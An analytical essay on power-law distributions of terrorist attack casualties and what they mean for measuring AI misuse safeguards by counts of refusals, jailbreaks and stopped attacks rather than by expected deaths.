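# Heavy-tailed casualties and what counting stopped attacks says about AI misuse safeguards

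## Counting attacks and counting casualties

Developers use misuse safeguards to keep people from causing serious harm with their AI systems. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that flag harmful text) on its inputs and outputs, and ban the accounts of people who keep trying to misuse it. Developers and outside testers mostly judge these safeguards by counting how often they work. But most terrorist attacks and other acts of mass violence kill few people or nobody, while a handful kill hundreds or thousands.

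Suppose a safeguard cuts the number of successful attacks by 90 percent. Expected casualties, meaning the probability-weighted average number of deaths per year, also fall by 90 percent if the attacks that still succeed are on average as deadly as the ones the safeguard stopped. If they are deadlier, expected casualties fall by less, possibly much less.

### From a query to a death

A person who wants an AI system's help with an attack sends it a query, which the model refuses or answers. After a refusal, the person may try to evade the safeguard, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer anyway. A misuse attempt is an effort by a person or group to cause serious harm with an AI system's help, whether or not they succeed. It can include many queries and take weeks or months. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025)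 uses a narrower definition that counts only efforts on which a novice spends more than two weeks. An attempt that ends in real harm to people is a successful attack, and its severity is the number of people it kills.

Each link in this chain has its own measure. Most of the usual measures of a safeguard are frequency measures, meaning that they count attempts, evasions or attacks without weighting them by severity.

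| Link | Usual measure | Frequency measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Refusal rate: the share of harmful test requests that the model declines | Yes |
| Evasion | Jailbreak success rate: the share of tries that get a harmful answer | Yes |
| Successful attack | Number of successful attacks per year | Yes |
| Deaths | Deaths per year, actual or expected | No |

Refusal rates are the easiest figures to collect, but they can't be converted into a number of deaths. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that 98.76 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's responses were harmless in tests that graded a single reply to a single request. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later model, gave 99.78 percent and called the test saturated, meaning scores had almost no room left to rise. The share of harmful replies thus fell from 1.24 to 0.22 percent, a drop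 of about four fifths, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic revises its test prompts. Anthropic was still reporting the same kind of rate for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

Testers measure evasion by red-teaming, which means paying people to attack the safeguard. Clymer and colleagues propose plotting, for each red-teamer, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. They concede that the results of large red-teaming exercises have been hard to connect to real decisions. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, write that AI companies typically check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and then add mitigations. They object that no one measures the risk itself, so no one can tell how much the mitigations reduce it.

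Fewer evasions of a safeguard may not mean fewer attacks. People refused by one model may switch to another or go ahead without one, and some who do get an answer would have failed anyway. Even if the safeguard does reduce the number of successful attacks, there is still the question of whether it reduces deaths.

### Attempts, success and harm

Risk analysts usually write expected harm as a product:

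expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × mean harm per success

The idea predates the current worry about AI. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis and colleagues at RAND, 2005) calculates terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences. Threat is the probability of a specific kind of attack on a specific target in a given period, such as the annual probability of an attack on a city's football stadium with a radiological weapon. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack causes damage, and consequences are the type and size of the damage if it does. The product is the expected annual consequences. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, found that the literature on terrorism risk centres on the same terms. Models of AI misuse have adopted this product, including the cyberattack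 model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

If there are 100 attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and a successful attack kills 35 people on average, expected deaths are 100 × 0.1 × 35 = 350 a year. A safeguard that lowers the probability of success to one in a hundred leaves one successful attack and 35 expected deaths a year, a 90 percent drop in both. The two fall by the same proportion only because the average number of deaths per successful attack is still 35. That average is taken over successful attacks of varying severity, so a safeguard that changes which attacks succeed can change it too.

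Worldwide terrorism figures show how much the mean number of deaths per attack can change from year to year. In 2023 the number of attacks fell by 22 percent, to 3,350, while deaths rose by 22 percent, to 8,352, according to Vision of Humanity's *Key findings from the 2024 Global Terrorism Index*. Deaths rose because the average number of people killed per attack went up by 56 percent, which more than offset the fall in attacks (0.78 × 1.56 ≈ 1.22). In 2025 attacks again fell by nearly 22 percent, but deaths also fell, by 28 percent, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026).

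Much of the contrast comes from single events. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, the deadliest attack of 2023, the Hamas assault on Israel on October 7, killed over 1,100 people, while the deadliest of 2025 killed 120. The October 7 attack was one of 3,350 in 2023 but caused roughly 13 percent of that year's deaths. Deaths would still have risen by 5 percent without it, and in Burkina Faso they rose by 68 percent even though attacks fell by 17 percent.

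None of this tests an AI safeguard, and 98 percent of the deaths in 2023 happened in countries at war. The figures also count actual deaths in particular years, which can differ a good deal from expected casualties. Deaths fell by 13 percent in 2024, which Vision of Humanity's *Terrorism is spreading despite a fall in attacks* attributes largely to the absence of another attack on the scale of October 7. A year without such an attack has fewer deaths even if the chance of one was as high as before.

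### Heavy tails

How well a mean describes a typical case depends on the distribution. Human height is the usual example of a quantity the mean describes well. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record measured 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. For the populations of American towns and cities, the ratio of largest to smallest is at least 150,000. New York had 8 million people in the 2000 census, and Duffield, Virginia, the smallest town according to the Guinness Book, had 52.

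Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, look at the 600 largest American cities, whose average population is 165,719. If city sizes followed a normal distribution (the bell curve, here without its lower end), we would expect the largest of the 600 to be about the size of Indianapolis, which has 781,870 people. New York is ten times larger and holds 8 percent of the people in the 600 cities. They add that if the heights of Americans followed a power law with about the present average, 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a male giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

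A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are far more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. (Under an exponential distribution, each further step of a fixed size cuts the remaining probability by the same factor, so very large values soon become practically impossible.) In a power law, the heavy-tailed distribution that terrorism researchers use most, the frequency of events of size x falls as x to the power of minus alpha:

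p(x) = C × x^(−α)

C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and α is the scaling exponent. With an α of 2.4, attacks that kill 200 people are about 5.3 times rarer than attacks that kill 100. Doubling the number of deaths has the same effect at every scale, so attacks that kill 2,000 are also about 5.3 times rarer than attacks that kill 1,000.

Often the more useful quantity is the probability that an attack kills at least x people. This follows a power law too, with an exponent smaller by one:

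P(at least x) = (x / x_min)^(−a), where a = α − 1

The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The formula includes x_min, the size at which the power law begins, because, as Newman notes, few real quantities follow a power law over their entire range. Sources differ in which exponent they quote. An alpha of 2.4 and a tail index of 1.4 describe the same distribution, and some textbooks use the letter alpha for the tail index. Some heavy-tailed quantities do not follow a power law. A common alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

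Statisticians call a power law with a sharp lower limit a Pareto distribution. Take one for attacks that starts at 10 deaths and has a tail index of 1.4, close to what Clauset and colleagues fitted to deaths in terrorist attacks. Its mean is

x_min × a / (a − 1) = 10 × 1.4 / 0.4 = 35 deaths

The share of attacks that kill at least 35 people, the mean, is (35 / 10)^(−1.4), or about 17 percent. About 83 percent therefore fall below the mean, and half of all attacks kill 16 people or fewer. Newman also derives a formula for the share of a total that comes from the largest events. It implies that the deadliest fraction P of attacks causes a fraction P^((a−1)/a) of the deaths. The deadliest 1 percent of attacks therefore cause 27 percent of the deaths, and the deadliest 10 percent cause 52 percent. The 83 percent of attacks below the mean cause only about 39 percent of the deaths.

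An exponential distribution with the same starting point and the same mean of 35 makes a useful contrast.

| Deaths in one attack | Probability, Pareto | Probability, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| At least 35 | 17 percent | 37 percent |
| At least 100 | 4.0 percent | 2.7 percent |
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 160 million billion |

The two are close at 100 deaths, and someone with records of a few dozen attacks could easily mistake one for the other, but they differ greatly at 1,000 deaths.

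If the tail is heavy enough, the usual summary statistics stop working. The variance of a power law, which measures how widely values spread around the mean, is infinite when alpha is 3 or less (a tail index of 2 or less). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring against losses from AI agents, warns that such losses could become heavy-tailed. An insurer facing more variable losses has to hold much more capital for the same expected loss. If the tails are heavy enough, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

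The mean is infinite when alpha is 2 or less (a tail index of 1 or less), even though any list of real attacks has a finite average and the world's population limits how many people can die. Newman explains an infinite mean as a statement about repeated samples. The average can differ enormously from one sample to the next, so the average of one sample is no guide to future ones.

The lower the tail index, the more the mean depends on the largest attack possible. With a tail index of 1.4 and a minimum of 10 deaths per attack, the mean is 33 deaths if no attack can kill more than 10,000 people, and only slightly higher, at 35, if the limit is a million. With a tail index of 0.8, the same limits give means of 159 and 460, so the result depends mostly on a guess about the worst attack possible. Some records of violence have a tail index this low. Newman estimated an alpha of 1.80, or a tail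 index of 0.8, for wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to population. Clauset and colleagues found an alpha of 2.38 for terrorist attacks, which is between 2 and 3, where the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.

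## How heavy the tail of terrorist casualties is

The alpha of 2.38 for terrorist attacks comes from a database that the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT) took over from RAND in 1998. By June 2006 it held 28,445 attacks since 1968, in 187 countries. Clauset and colleagues analysed the 10,878 that killed or injured someone, because they thought these were the least prone to reporting bias. Of these, 9,101 killed at least one person. These fatal attacks killed 4.35 people on average, with a standard deviation more than seven times as large. The deadliest, in New York on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749 people, about 7 percent of all the deaths.

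### Fitting the exponent

A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so researchers used to estimate its exponent by fitting a regression line to the points. That method gives biased estimates. Clauset and colleagues instead used maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed death tolls most probable.

They also had to choose x_min, the size at which the power law starts, because small attacks don't follow it. For each candidate x_min, they estimated alpha from the attacks at or above that size. Then they measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and kept the x_min with the smallest gap. For deaths this was 12, which left 547 attacks, or 6 percent of the deadly ones, and gave an alpha of 2.38 with a standard error of 0.06. To check the fit, they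 drew many artificial samples from the fitted power law. At least 94 percent of these were further from the curve than the real attacks were, so the real data look like an ordinary sample from a power law.

The estimate has changed with the data. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young fitted the attacks up to 2004 and found an alpha of 2.21 for attacks that killed at least 8 people. When Clauset and colleagues fitted two-year windows separately, alpha was around 2 until 1998 and around 2.5 afterwards. They suspect that the jump comes more from record-keeping than from a change in terrorism, because the database covered few domestic attacks before 1998.

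### The chance of an attack as large as 9/11

The New York attack killed more than five times as many people as the next deadliest in the database, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007 that killed about 500. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether it was a freak event or one that the other attacks should have led us to expect. By then the database held 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Their method is a bootstrap, which means that they resampled the record many times to see how much the answer depends on which attacks happened to be in it:

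1. Remove the New York attack from the record, so that it can't influence the estimate of its own probability.
2. Draw a new record of the same length at random from the remaining attacks, with replacement. Some attacks then appear several times and others not at all.
3. Fit a tail to this new record and count the attacks that fall in it.
4. From the fitted tail, calculate the chance that at least one of that many attacks, plus one for the attack removed, kills 2,749 people or more.
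5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and average the results. Their spread gives a confidence interval.

A calculation by hand gives nearly the same answer. In the real record, 994 attacks killed at least 10 people. With an alpha of 2.4, the chance that one of these kills at least 2,749 is (2,749 / 10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. We would expect 994 / 2,600 ≈ 0.38 such attacks in the 40 years, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32 percent.

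Clauset and Woodard ran the bootstrap with a power-law tail and with two alternatives, the log-normal and the stretched exponential. The stretched exponential's probabilities fall off more slowly than those of an ordinary exponential distribution.

| Tail | Chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90 percent interval | Chance per deadly attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30 percent | 20–41 percent | 1 in 37,000 |
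| Power law, starting point estimated afresh in each sample | 35 percent | 18–67 percent | 1 in 29,000 |
| Stretched exponential, starting at 10 deaths | 19 percent | 12–27 percent | 1 in 64,000 |
| Log-normal, starting at 10 deaths | 11 percent | 6–17 percent | 1 in 111,000 |

An event with a probability of 11 to 35 percent is not a statistical outlier under any of these tails. The calculation assumes that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, an assumption Clauset and Woodard defend only for worldwide attacks over decades. The record contains only attacks that went ahead, so the estimates already reflect whatever police and intelligence services prevented.

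Estimates from a second source, the Global Terrorism Database, were similar but much less certain. It uses a broader definition of terrorism and contains 38,255 deadly events from 1970 to 2007, including a massacre of 1,180 refugees in Rwanda in 1994. The best fit had an alpha of 2.91 starting at 39 deaths, a lighter tail than in the first source, but the resampled fits fell into two clusters, one near 2.9 and a larger one near 2.4. The estimated chance of an attack as deadly as 9/11 was 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent. Part of the problem is that many of the recorded death tolls are round numbers such as 100 or 200, presumably because they are estimates.

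### Why the data can't settle the shape of the tail

Clauset and colleagues rejected the log-normal in 2007. But when Clauset and Woodard later compared the power law with the log-normal and the stretched exponential for the tail above 10 deaths, neither alternative fit significantly better or worse than the power law. The p-values were 0.78 for the log-normal and 0.44 for the stretched exponential, and a value below about 0.05 would have indicated a significant difference.

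This is because the three curves nearly coincide where most of the attacks are. An alpha of 2.4 implies that only about 40 of the 994 severe attacks would kill 100 people or more, and only one attack in the record killed more than about 500. The curves separate mainly beyond that point, so more data on ordinary attacks would do little to distinguish them.

The choice between a power law and a log-normal changes the probability of events larger than any in the record. The two fitted curves give roughly the same probability for attacks that kill at least 100 people, but the log-normal gives an attack as large as 9/11 only about a third of the power law's probability. A log-normal tail constructed to match these two ratios gives an attack that kills 100,000 people about a sixtieth of the power law's probability. Under this log-normal, the mean for severe attacks hardly changes (about 32 deaths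 instead of 35), but the deadliest 1 percent of them cause about 17 percent of the deaths instead of 27 percent.

The claim that a few attacks account for a large share of the deaths doesn't depend on the power law being right, though the size of the share does. But any estimate of the probability of an attack with 100,000 deaths comes almost entirely from the choice of curve.

### The share of deaths from the largest attacks

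The 27 percent follows from Newman's formula, which takes only a few lines to derive. Start from the fraction p of attacks that kill at least x people:

p = (x / x_min)^(−a)

To get these attacks' share of the deaths, multiply each severity by its probability, add up from x to infinity, and divide by the mean. The result is

share = (x / x_min)^(1−a)

The first equation gives x / x_min = p^(−1/a). Putting this into the second gives

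share = p^(1 − 1/a)

The share depends only on the tail index a, not on the starting point x_min. The formula holds only if the mean is finite, which requires a to be greater than 1.

| Tail index a | Alpha | Share of deaths from the deadliest 10 percent | Share from the deadliest 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 81 percent | 66 percent |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 68 percent | 46 percent |
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 52 percent | 27 percent |
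| 1.9 | 2.9 | 34 percent | 11 percent |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 25 percent | 6 percent |

Small changes in the exponent make a large difference. The second row is close to the first estimate by Clauset and Young, the third to later estimates from the same database, and the fourth to the best fit in the Global Terrorism Database. Depending on which estimate we accept, the deadliest 1 percent of severe attacks cause between a ninth and nearly half of the deaths.

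The shares also refer only to attacks in the tail, and most attacks that kill anyone are smaller. If the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths averaged about 42 deaths each, as the fitted curve implies, then a small minority of attacks caused close to three fifths of all the deaths in the database. But the deaths within the tail are not all concentrated in the very largest attacks. With a tail index of 1.4 and a tail starting at 10 deaths, the deadliest tenth of severe attacks are those that kill more than about 52 people. The other nine tenths still cause 48 percent of the severe attacks' deaths. At that index, a safeguard that prevented only attacks on the scale of 9/11 would leave most of the expected deaths from conventional terrorism. At a tail index of 1.1 it would not, because attacks with more than about 660 deaths would cause 66 percent of the total.

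### When the worst possible attack sets the average

Some subsets of the record have heavier tails than the whole. Clauset and Woodard estimated an alpha of 1.93, with a standard error of 0.04, for international attacks, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries. These attacks make up 12 percent of the events. Their tail index is 0.93, which is below 1, so the mean is infinite unless something limits the size of an attack. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 48 percent chance that international attacks alone would include one the size of 9/11. This is higher than their estimate for all attacks together, although the confidence intervals overlap.

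This result is uncertain. The database doesn't label attacks as international, so Clauset and Woodard used the attacks from before 1998, which mostly were. The deadliest of these in Clauset and Young's data killed 329 people. Clauset and Young thought that a power law with a cutoff might describe the period best. With that cutoff, probabilities start to fall faster from about 87 deaths, which makes the mean finite.

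To see how much a limit matters, suppose no attack can kill more than M people, and count any attack that the power law would make larger as killing exactly M. The mean is then

x_min × (a − (M / x_min)^(1−a)) / (a − 1)

When a is above 1, the term containing M shrinks towards zero as M grows, and the mean approaches x_min × a / (a − 1). When a is below 1, the same term grows without limit. The table shows the mean number of deaths per attack for tails that start at 10 deaths.

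| Tail index a | Cap of 10,000 deaths | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| 1.1 | 60 | 78 | 90 |
| 0.93 | 99 | 187 | 309 |
| 0.5 | 620 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

When the tail index is just below 1, as it is for international attacks, raising the cap on deaths per attack a hundredfold roughly doubles the mean death toll. When the index is 0.5, the same increase multiplies the mean by ten, so the expected toll depends almost entirely on the cap. With a cap of a million deaths, attacks that kill at least 100,000 contribute about 84 percent of the expected deaths when the index is 0.5, and less than 2 percent when it is 1.4.

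The size of a crowd or building sets a practical limit on the casualties from a bomb or gun, but the only firm limit for a contagious pathogen is the world's population. The tail index that Clauset and colleagues found for chemical and biological attacks, counting injuries as well as deaths, is also 0.5. That estimate rests on very little data.

Attacks in rich countries also seem to have a heavier tail. Counting injuries as well as deaths, Clauset and colleagues found an alpha of 2.02 for attacks in member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), against 2.51 elsewhere. This fit is also sensitive to where the tail is assumed to start. Clauset and Woodard put the 40-year chance of a 9/11-sized attack in OECD countries at 3 percent when the fitting procedure chose the starting point, and at 23 percent when they fixed it at 10 deaths.

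### Attacks since 2007

Later work has fitted power laws to far more data, mostly on wars. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2018) fits a separate power law to each of 273 armed conflicts between 1989 and 2016, covering 105,685 events, and to each of 60 terrorist organisations, covering 16,399 deadly attacks between 1998 and 2016. In both sets alpha clustered around 2.5, which corresponds to a tail index of 1.5. At that value the deadliest 1 percent of severe attacks cause about 22 percent of the deaths. But alpha ranged from 1.6 to 4.0 across the middle 95 percent of the conflicts. At the lower end the cap determines the mean, and at the upper end the deadliest 1 percent cause only about 5 percent of the deaths.

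Spagat and colleagues then tested whether the pattern carries over from some conflicts to others. They fitted power laws to a random third of the conflicts and used the range of exponents to predict, for the remaining two thirds, how many events of a given size there would be for each event at least twice that size. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits. For sizes of 10 and 20 deaths, and of 20 and 40, the predicted range contained the true ratio in more than 80 percent of conflicts in the typical run. Predictions were less accurate for very large events, because such events are scarce. The power law also gave narrower predictions than the log-normal with little or no loss of accuracy, but this comparison used events of 10 and 15 deaths, so it is weak evidence about which curve is right at 1,000.

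They also argue that a conflict with only small events so far can still produce very large ones. This follows if the same power law holds for events larger than any the conflict has had. In 50 of the 273 conflicts, the deadliest event had killed 20 people, and 17 of these conflicts were still active in 2016. The argument is a reason for caution, but no one has yet observed such escalation as a regular pattern.

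*Common statistical patterns in urban terrorism* analyzes more than 30,000 events over 13 years, city by city, and also finds that deaths per attack follow power laws, with parameters that vary between cities and over time. Death tolls do not correlate with city population, whereas Clauset and colleagues had found a weak correlation. The lack of correlation rules out the simplest explanation of the heavy tail, that city sizes follow a power law and attacks in bigger cities kill more people.

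The October 7 attack of 2023, which killed over 1,100 people, fits the older curve. With a tail index of 1.4, about 1 in 720 severe attacks kills at least that many. At that rate, we would expect 1.4 attacks of this size or larger among the 994 severe attacks from 1968 to 2007, and there was one. What counts as one attack is less clear. Each record in the MIPT database covers a single target in one city on one day, so September 11 appears as three events, in New York, Washington and Shanksville. Hamas struck many towns, army bases and a music festival on October 7, so the same rule would split that attack into dozens of smaller events and make the tail look lighter. The plot is a more natural unit for judging safeguards, because stopping a plot prevents all of its deaths.

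*Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (Huo, Manrique and colleagues, 2024) reports that alpha for events in Gaza and the West Bank fell after October 7 from 2.6 to 2.0, where the mean is no longer finite. But the later events come mostly from the war in Gaza, so the shift reflects deaths in that war more than terrorist attacks.

The most recent fits come from *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026), in which Abdou and Johnson divided the fighting in the two countries from 2023 to 2025 into nine periods. Alpha was between 2.5 and 3.5 in most periods, but the data clearly departed from a power law in eight. Abdou and Johnson call their fits very crude approximations and blame small and incomplete data sets. Deaths per event still vary far more than a bell curve would allow, but the largest events account for a much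 smaller share of deaths at an alpha of 3.5 than at 2.4.

### Where the tail might come from

Clauset and colleagues propose one of the two main explanations for the heavy tail. The longer a group plans, the more people its attack could kill, but the more likely it is that the police find out or the group gives up. Suppose each month of planning doubles the potential death toll, and half of the remaining plots fail each month. Then the number of attacks with at least a given death toll halves each time that toll doubles, which is a power law with a tail index of 1. If 62 percent of the remaining plots fail each month, the index is 1.4. Under this explanation, the heavy tail consists of the attacks that remain after states have stopped most of the largest plots.

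The other explanation is based on the size of groups. In *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, Clauset and Wiegel (2009) model a large pool of people inclined to terrorism who form cells. Two cells merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes, which is the number of possible contacts between their members. Occasionally a cell breaks up into individuals. Each cell is equally likely to attack, and the number of people it kills is proportional to its size. Cell sizes then settle into a power law with an alpha of exactly 2.5, regardless of what makes the cells break up. Huo and colleagues, and Abdou and Johnson, use versions of this model in which alpha varies with how far apart fighters can cooperate or how robust large groups are.

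Clauset and colleagues pointed out that a universal exponent of 2.5 is hard to reconcile with exponents that differ by weapon and by country, and Clauset and Wiegel concede that nobody has systematically tested the model's assumptions about cells. The model assumes that deaths are proportional to the number of attackers, which fits an assault by a large force, such as October 7, but not a lone attacker with a pathogen, because the death toll would then depend on the pathogen. Even if the cell model correctly explains conventional terrorism, we can't use its exponent to predict the death tolls of biological attacks.

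### Chemical and biological attacks

The tail index of 0.5 for chemical and biological attacks was estimated from 19 events, counting injuries as well as deaths. One event dominates the list, the 1995 release of the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The MIPT database recorded 5,012 casualties for it, a figure that Clauset and colleagues themselves called erroneously high. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* lists 5,500 injured, while *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* lists 500. The attack is among the largest terrorist attacks on record by number of injured, but its death toll of about a dozen puts it in the lower part of the tail.

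Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance of an attack as deadly as 9/11 separately for each type of weapon. For 1968 to 2007, they got 37 percent for explosives, 14 percent for fire, 12 percent for firearms and 2 percent (with an interval of 0 to 9 percent) for chemical or biological weapons. They explain the last figure by saying that chemical and biological attacks have been so rare at every size that their heavier tail doesn't make up for it. The estimate would rise if such attacks became more common, which people worry will happen if AI systems help attackers.

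Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, counted 565 events between 1990 and 2020 in which non-state actors used, planned to use, or threatened to use chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapons.

| Agent | Events | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 | 2.2 |
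| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 | 0.15 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The events add up to more than 565 because some involved several agents. The averages are low partly because the database includes plots and threats that hurt no one, so they aren't directly comparable with the 4.35 deaths per deadly attack in the MIPT data. The totals also differ greatly between sources. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* covers 353 chemical incidents over a longer period but only 44 deaths, less than a twentieth of Tin and colleagues' figure.

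Biological attacks have no tail to fit, because the database records only 19 deaths from them in all. No single attack can have killed more than 19 people, and at most one can have killed 10 or more. The record shows that biological attacks have killed very few people so far, but it doesn't support the idea that their deaths follow a power law, whether with an exponent of 2.4, 1.5, or any other value. It is also not evidence against a very heavy tail, since under such a tail a short list of attacks will usually contain only small ones.

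Natural epidemics offer a longer record, and a contagious agent released by an attacker would spread in much the same way. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed historical death tolls in response to a claim that they are strongly fat-tailed, meaning that the largest ones follow a power law. The data were compatible with a power law, and there are theoretical reasons to expect one, but distributions without a fat tail could explain the data equally well. Even a firm answer would not fully apply to attacks, because an attacker could choose or modify a pathogen in ways that natural outbreaks don't reflect. Anyone who models the expected deaths from biological attacks therefore has to assume both a tail index and a cap on deaths. If the assumed index is well below 1, the cap largely determines the result.

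## When fewer attacks means proportionally fewer deaths

A developer who can't say how many deaths to expect from misuse may still be able to say by what percentage a safeguard reduces them. This is easy under uniform stopping, where the safeguard stops every attack with the same probability, regardless of how severe the attack would have been. The best argument for frequency measures is that if such a safeguard cuts successful attacks by 90 percent, expected deaths also fall by 90 percent, however heavy the tail.

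### Uniform stopping

Suppose that successful attacks occur at random, at an average rate of λ per year. Each kills a number of people drawn independently from the same distribution, with mean m. Expected deaths per year are then

λ × m

Over 40 years, the MIPT database records 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people, or about 25 a year. At the fitted mean of 35 deaths per attack, that is about 870 expected deaths a year.

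Now add a safeguard that stops each attack with probability r. On average (1 − r) × λ attacks a year still succeed. Because the safeguard stops large and small attacks equally often, the ones that get through have the same mean severity as before, and expected deaths are

(1 − r) × λ × m

With r = 0.9, about 2.5 attacks and 87 deaths a year remain. The tail index affects m, but m is the same before and after, so it cancels out of the percentage.

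The attack that gets through could be the catastrophic one, but the safeguard has the same 90 percent chance of stopping that attack as any other. Suppose ten attacks are planned, nine of which would kill 10 people each and one of which would kill 1,000, for a total of 1,090 deaths. If the safeguard stops the large attack, the others kill 9 people on average. The large attack has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, which would bring the average total to 1,009. The overall average is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1,009 = 109, a tenth of 1,090, although the actual total would be either at most 90 or at least 1,000.

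The result rests on three premises:

1. The probability that the safeguard stops an attack does not depend on how many people the attack would have killed.
2. Attackers do not adapt, for example by switching to a deadlier plan after a refusal.
3. The mean severity is finite.

The third is the least demanding. With a tail index of 1 or less and no limit on the size of an attack, expected deaths are infinite both with and without the safeguard, so a percentage reduction has no meaning. But any limit, even the world's population, makes expected deaths finite. The percentage reduction is then the same whatever the limit, although expected deaths may depend heavily on it.

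The model also assumes random timing and independent severities, but the result doesn't need either. Clauset and Woodard made similar assumptions when they estimated the chance of an attack as large as 9/11, and several researchers objected in the same journal, each under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. White (2013) noted that attacks cluster in time, with one making others more likely soon afterwards. Gill (2013) argued that attacks from 1968 to 2007 can't all come from one distribution, since terrorism declined in Western Europe and emerged in Eastern Europe during those years. These objections matter for forecasts but don't affect this result, because expected deaths are a sum over attacks, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the attacks influence one another. If one region's attacks are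 deadlier than another's, a safeguard that stops 90 percent of the attacks in each still removes 90 percent of the expected deaths in each, and therefore in total.

White also suggests that different processes may produce different levels of terrorist activity. If a safeguard worked against only one of those processes, its chance of stopping an attack would depend on the attack's severity.

In the formula, r is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguard prevents, not a refusal rate. The result therefore supports only one of the usual frequency measures, the number of successful attacks.

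Under uniform stopping, the number of attacks is a better guide to the fall in expected deaths than the number of deaths. The relative error of an attack count shrinks with the square root of the number of attacks, so halving the error takes four times as many attacks. For a death total with a tail index of 1.4, halving the relative error takes about eleven times as many, because a single large attack can outweigh many small ones. If the premises hold, someone with a few years of records would do better to count attacks than deaths.

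### Group size and severity

The chance of stopping an attack would depend on its severity if the attackers who are easiest to stop also killed the fewest people. Small, inexperienced groups seem likely to fit this description, since larger groups have more money, weapons and specialists. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, tested whether larger and more experienced groups carry out deadlier attacks.

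The attack data come from the MIPT database, and the data on group size come from expert estimates for 381 groups. The experts sorted the groups into four classes by their largest membership between 1998 and 2005, from under 100 people to over 10,000. The analysis of size uses only the 80 groups that carried out at least two deadly attacks in those years. The analysis of experience, meaning the number of attacks a group has already carried out, covers 910 organisations.

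Groups attacked faster as they gained experience. The median wait for the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth. Clauset and Gleditsch attribute this to recruitment. Each attack attracts new members, who form new cells, and the cells plan attacks in parallel. A single attack takes as long to plan as before, but the group attacks more often. Larger groups also had shorter waits between deadly attacks.

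Severity showed no such trend. The correlation between an attack's severity and the group's experience was −0.024, not statistically significant (p = 0.17). A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed 5.1. The severity of a group's deadliest attack also did not predict the group's size, once the analysis accounted for how often and how quickly the group attacked. Large groups kill more people in total because they carry out more attacks.

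This finding supports the use of frequency measures, because if a policy stopped only attacks by small groups, or only those by large ones, the remaining attacks would be about as deadly on average as the ones it stopped. The finding also counts against explanations of the heavy tail in which deaths are proportional to group size, such as the cell model of Clauset and Wiegel. Clauset and Gleditsch consider such models increasingly unlikely because the predicted relationship doesn't appear in the data.

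But the averages are less certain than their standard errors suggest. Clauset and Gleditsch give a standard error of 0.9 for the average of 6.7 deaths and 0.6 for the average of 5.1. With a tail index near 1.4, the variance is infinite, so a standard error computed from a sample can be far too small. One additional attack that killed a few thousand people could reverse the order of the two averages.

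More importantly, neither size nor experience measures technical skill. A group can have thousands of members and a long record of bombings without anyone who could culture a pathogen, while a trained biologist working alone would be in the smallest size class. Most of the attacks involved conventional weapons, and none of the attackers had to get past an AI safeguard. We would expect skill to matter for AI misuse because it could help a person evade a safeguard and cause more deaths. The study gives no evidence on that connection.

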